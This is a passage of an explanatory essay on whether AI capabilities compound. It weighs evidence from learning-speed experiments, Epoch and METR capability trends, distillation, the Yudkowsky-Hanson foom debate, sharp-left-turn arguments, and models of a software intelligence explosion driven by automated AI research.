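Continuous scores can also show sharp differences between training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested small models on longer sums than they had trained on. The models fell into two groups, one much better than the other. The two groups remained when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token instead of by exact match.

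Some tasks are impossible for networks below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever metric is used. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that all jumps in ability are artefacts of the metric, but it concerns what a network can represent, not how fast it learns.

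A real change during training may not last. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), models switched back and forth between behaviours during pretraining, and the switches also appeared in the probabilities they gave to correct and incorrect answers. Meanwhile, their scores on ten common datasets stayed stable. Researchers who test only a few checkpoints could easily mistake one of these switches for a permanent new ability.

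### Telling a faster score from faster learning

For a task that requires several skills, researchers can measure accuracy on each skill throughout training and multiply the results to predict the combined score. If accuracy on each of five skills rises from 64% to 87% to 95%, the predicted score rises from 11% to 50% to about 77%. When the real score matches the prediction, researchers don't need to assume that the model learned anything faster.

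A model could score higher than predicted because it has learned to correct its mistakes, or because its errors in different skills fall on the same examples. Five skills at 87% accuracy each give a combined score of 35% if their errors never fall on the same example, and 87% if they always do. Researchers therefore need to test all the skills on the same examples to measure this overlap.

*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends analyzing easy and hard questions separately, varying the prompts, and looking for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump. These checks can show that a jump is real, but showing that learning sped up would require evidence that the error rate on individual skills began falling faster or that the model needed fewer examples to learn a new skill.

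In RL, however, a faster-rising score can speed up learning. If step accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 7.7%, and the chance that a group of eight attempts includes at least one success rises from about 4% to 47%. When only complete solutions earn a reward, this gives the model far more successes to learn from, as in Lee and colleagues' model of shaping.

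This speed-up fades once most attempts succeed, but developers can then switch to longer tasks. For learning to compound this way, each doubling of task length would have to take less training than the one before. Sinha and colleagues tested only finished models, so their experiments can't show whether this happens.

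## What does this imply for how quickly AI capabilities grow?

The experiments described so far measure how much a network improves per unit of training. Forecasters usually want to know how much the best AI systems will improve per year. Yearly progress also depends on how much companies spend, what they carry over from older models to new ones, and how quickly researchers find better methods.

AI progress could speed up further progress in three ways. Features that a network learns early can speed up its later learning. Developers can reuse an older model's weights or train a new model on text that the older one wrote. AI systems can also help researchers write code, run experiments and find better training methods.

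The evidence on learning speed directly concerns only learning within a single network. A network whose own learning is slowing down might still program well enough to help researchers build a better successor, so compounding within one network and compounding from one network to the next need separate evidence.

### How fast the frontier has moved

The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It later found that the best score had risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Other models improved by 6 points a year.

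METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task horizons by how long the tasks take skilled people. It first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. For models released since 2024, the doubling time is closer to three or four months.

These measurements are no longer reliable for the best models. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but the new set was soon too easy for the best models as well. By May, METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, so its chart can't show whether the doubling has continued.

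An index that rises steadily and a horizon that grows exponentially can describe the same progress. For example, if every 5 points on the index doubles the horizon and the index rises by 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year.

| Months | Index | Task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 hour |
| 4 | 145 | 2 hours |
| 8 | 150 | 4 hours |
| 12 | 155 | 8 hours |

The index behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, as Elo points do for chess strength, so we can't tell from either curve alone whether learning compounds.

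### Growth without compounding

Both trends could also come from inputs that grow exponentially. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the index depends on training compute, and its figure implies that each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points. The table compares a developer who multiplies compute by ten every year with one who adds a fixed amount of compute every year.

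| Year | Compute, multiplied by 10 | Gain in index | Compute, increased by 9 | Gain in index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 100 | 15 | 19 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 15 | 28 | 2.5 |

Both developers face the same diminishing returns, and their models' earlier learning does not speed up later learning. The first developer gets steady gains in the index, and exponential growth in the horizon, only by spending ten times as much each year.

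Real inputs have grown at about this pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, and that better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Together, these are equivalent to multiplying compute by 12 to 15 each year, which would raise the index by 16 to 18 points, compared with the actual rise of about 14.

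The match is only rough. Public data on training compute since 2024 is scarce. Newer models also tend to use more compute, so the 15 points per tenfold increase may already include some of the benefit of better software.

Better models also bring in revenue that can pay for more compute, and this feedback loop could speed up progress even if no network ever learned faster because of what it already knew. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026 up to the time he wrote. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investors still pay for most of the companies' spending.

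### What happened in 2024?

Steady growth in inputs doesn't explain why the index's growth sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, and repeated this as they added more data.

On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests), two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. That looks more like a single change of method than like compounding, which would keep steepening the curve. But several curves that keep steepening predicted the data nearly as well, so the comparison can't establish which explanation is right.

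It also can't show which change was responsible. Within a few months, developers began using more compute per answer, doing more RL, and training models to write out their reasoning. All of these could have contributed.

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent RL training has not focused on these conditions. Epoch's researchers had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, so they could have missed a change.

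The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes it easy to reward correct attempts in reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### What one model passes on to the next

The most direct way to reuse a model is distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer weights. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

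This is weak transfer, because the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Training both took 103% of the original compute. Distillation therefore copies an existing ability with much less compute, but copying alone doesn't make the student better than its teacher. Developers may get further by having a model write many solutions, keeping the ones that pass a check, and training the next model on those.

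In his Epoch article, Anson Ho guesses that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. A separate Epoch AI analysis found a reduction of about 6 times. Ho thinks much of the reduction comes from better data, including distillation and text generated by earlier models.

How much of the progress comes from earlier models is still unknown. Companies also pay people to write and select training data. Ho notes that some studies found very fast progress even though researchers tried to exclude distilled models and generated text.

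Some apparent progress may come from old inventions. Ho describes experiments in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, when each used 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The same invention therefore saves more as developers use more compute, and this can appear as new improvement in statistics on software progress. The largest savings in this study are less certain because the researchers extrapolated them across five orders of magnitude in compute.

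Reuse can help every new model without the gains compounding. If data from each model halves the compute its successor needs, and the budget stays the same, every generation adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the index to accelerate, later generations would have to save a larger share of the compute or arrive sooner. None of these estimates tracks the saving across a series of generations, so we don't know whether either is happening.

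### Cascades and cycles

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated the idea of runaway AI progress. People often call such a sudden, self-driven rise in capability "foom".

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight...* (2008), Yudkowsky described several ways improvement can speed up. In a cascade, one development makes another easier. In a cycle, the output of one round becomes the input of the next, as in a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission triggers more than one other on average. He argued that an AI able to redesign its own algorithms would create a stronger form of feedback, because each improvement would make it better at finding more.

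Experiments on neural networks strongly support cascades, in which learning one thing speeds up learning the next. In staircase tasks, learning each pattern makes the next one easier to detect. Mixing simpler logic puzzles into the training data cut the training needed for a harder puzzle by about a third.

These results give much less support to the idea of cycles that keep growing. In the Random Hierarchy Model, learning each level helps with learning the next, but the next still takes more data than the one before. The best example of a growing cycle is the network that learned ten visual tasks faster and faster, but in longer series of tasks, other networks eventually learned more slowly.

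These experiments provide no evidence about an AI that redesigns its own algorithms, because researchers chose the learning algorithm in advance and the networks couldn't change it.

In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson argued that if machines could replace most human labour, the economy might double in weeks or months instead of years. His main doubt was whether a single project could race ahead of everyone else. He expected capability to depend on a large stock of knowledge and many modest innovations, which would spread between competitors.

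A smooth loss curve can contain a great many small, separate improvements, which fits Hanson's view of knowledge. But networks also learn some broadly useful skills, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in a text, so learning isn't just collecting facts. Experiments on learning speed can't show whether innovations spread between companies, because that depends on business and secrecy.

### The sharp left turn

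In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that AI capabilities may at some point start to generalize very widely and improve abruptly, which he called the "sharp left turn". The safety concern is that a system's good behaviour might not generalize as far as its abilities.

The argument relies on two claims. The first is that a skill learned in training can be general enough to work in many new areas at once. The second is that this has already happened in humans, whose brains evolved for survival and reproduction but who went on to do mathematics and build rockets with little further genetic change.

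The evidence on general skills is mixed. Pretraining on text helps with Python, and starting training with formal proofs improved results on a range of language tasks. But when Tan and colleagues used RL to train models on mathematics, the models hardly improved at programming or science. These experiments used models much weaker than today's best, so they can't rule out a wider effect in stronger ones.

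Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed the comparison with human history in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution changes genes, and almost everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies.
2. Human culture allowed people to pass on much more of what they had learned, so knowledge built up far faster than genes could change.
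3. The sudden rise in human abilities therefore came from removing an obstacle peculiar to evolution.
4. AI training doesn't have this obstacle, because gradient descent stores what the network learns directly in its weights. We therefore have no reason to expect the same kind of jump.

The experiments mostly support the last step. Weights can preserve useful learning even when a network seems to have forgotten it, as with the speech models that relearned German. But a language model loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone. A reliable way to store that learning could speed up progress, although developers can already capture some of it by training on a model's earlier work.

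Pope also allowed that AI progress could be fast for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research or seeking out their own training data. His argument is about what we can infer from human evolution, so it doesn't show that AI progress will be gradual.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse: An opinionated review* (2025), Steven Byrnes argued that the important question is whether AI systems can learn autonomously, meaning they generate new ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them, as people do in science. Pretraining on human text is different because people have already done most of that work. If he is right, how fast a model learns from text is a poor guide to how fast an autonomous learner would improve.

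RL comes closer to what Byrnes describes, since a model generates its own attempts and training selects the successful ones. But the RL experiments described earlier covered only one round each, so they don't show whether ideas accumulate. Testing Byrnes's idea would require many rounds, with each new set of problems depending on methods the model discovered in earlier rounds.

### Feedback through AI research

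*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) considers a case in which AI systems do all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency.

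The simplest version of this model is the growth equation with φ = 2 − 1/r, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research doubles. If r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 29% less time than the one before, and if r = ½, each takes twice as long as the one before.

According to Ho, some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it. He adds that many of them assume software progress is only threefold a year, and that a higher rate would raise r. But if new methods yield large savings only when developers also use more training compute, a fixed supply of chips would limit progress.

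In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper for Forethought, Toby Ord highlights generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. He describes a simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of computers, which doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

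If each pass through the loop takes at least, say, a month, at most 48 passes fit into four years, so capability stays finite however large each improvement is. Ord thinks some minimum is very likely, because training runs and experiments take time. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while as the passes get shorter.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. They multiplied three quantities:

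- how much additional research improves algorithms (about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year)
- how much a more capable AI adds to research
- how much better algorithms raise AI capability (about 6.5 index points for each unit on a natural-log scale of efficiency)

For the loop to sustain itself, the product must be greater than 1, so AI must increase research productivity by at least 15% for each index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably doesn't sustain itself yet, but think it is getting stronger.

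The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed pace of software progress. The table shows the calculation for other rates of progress, with all other assumptions unchanged.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 24% |
| 3 times (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 7% |
| 50 times | 4% |

Under Ho's best guess, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high. If AI had only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, which is again too little. The required gain would also be higher if research inputs are growing faster than assumed. For example, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

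Even a loop that sustains itself for a while may eventually stop. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. AI may also improve much more at the easily checked tasks that help with AI research than at other work. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calculation very loose but say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

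### A faster year at Anthropic

METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its review in November 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier.

Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that figure very uncertain.

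This seems to conflict with Epoch's straight line, but METR also counted models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful from the published report. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR gave these estimates very little weight.

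A doubling of speed is a large change, but it doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. The company kept adding compute during the year, and the gain from adopting AI assistants may be mostly one-time. A further increase in speed while the other inputs stayed constant would be stronger evidence. Even without a further increase, the effects could be serious. Ord points out that if AI simply made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

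### What a forecaster can infer from learning speed

Experiments on learning speed are most useful for predicting similar training runs. A forecaster can expect the loss to fall more and more slowly, and extra pretraining to speed up RL by less and less. A better data mix can give a substantial gain, but there is little reason to assume the same change will give an equal gain again.

AI progress does not necessarily slow down when a loss curve flattens, because companies can offset diminishing returns by multiplying their inputs, and small reductions in error can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. Rapid doubling in the length of tasks models can complete is therefore not proof that networks learn faster the more they know.

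These experiments affect that forecast through only one of Cunningham and colleagues' three quantities, the gain in capability from better algorithms. If networks gain less from each improvement in efficiency, AI has to help researchers more to keep progress accelerating. The experiments don't measure how much AI actually helps researchers or limit how much it could.

Developers could test directly whether learning speeds up from one generation of models to the next. They would need a task that no model could have learned from earlier data. They could then train each generation on the same examples and measure how much training it takes to improve from one fixed score to another, so that a higher starting score isn't mistaken for faster learning. Learning would be speeding up if each generation needed less training than the one before. The speed-up would be growing if each generation also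 cut the required training by a larger percentage than the previous generation did.
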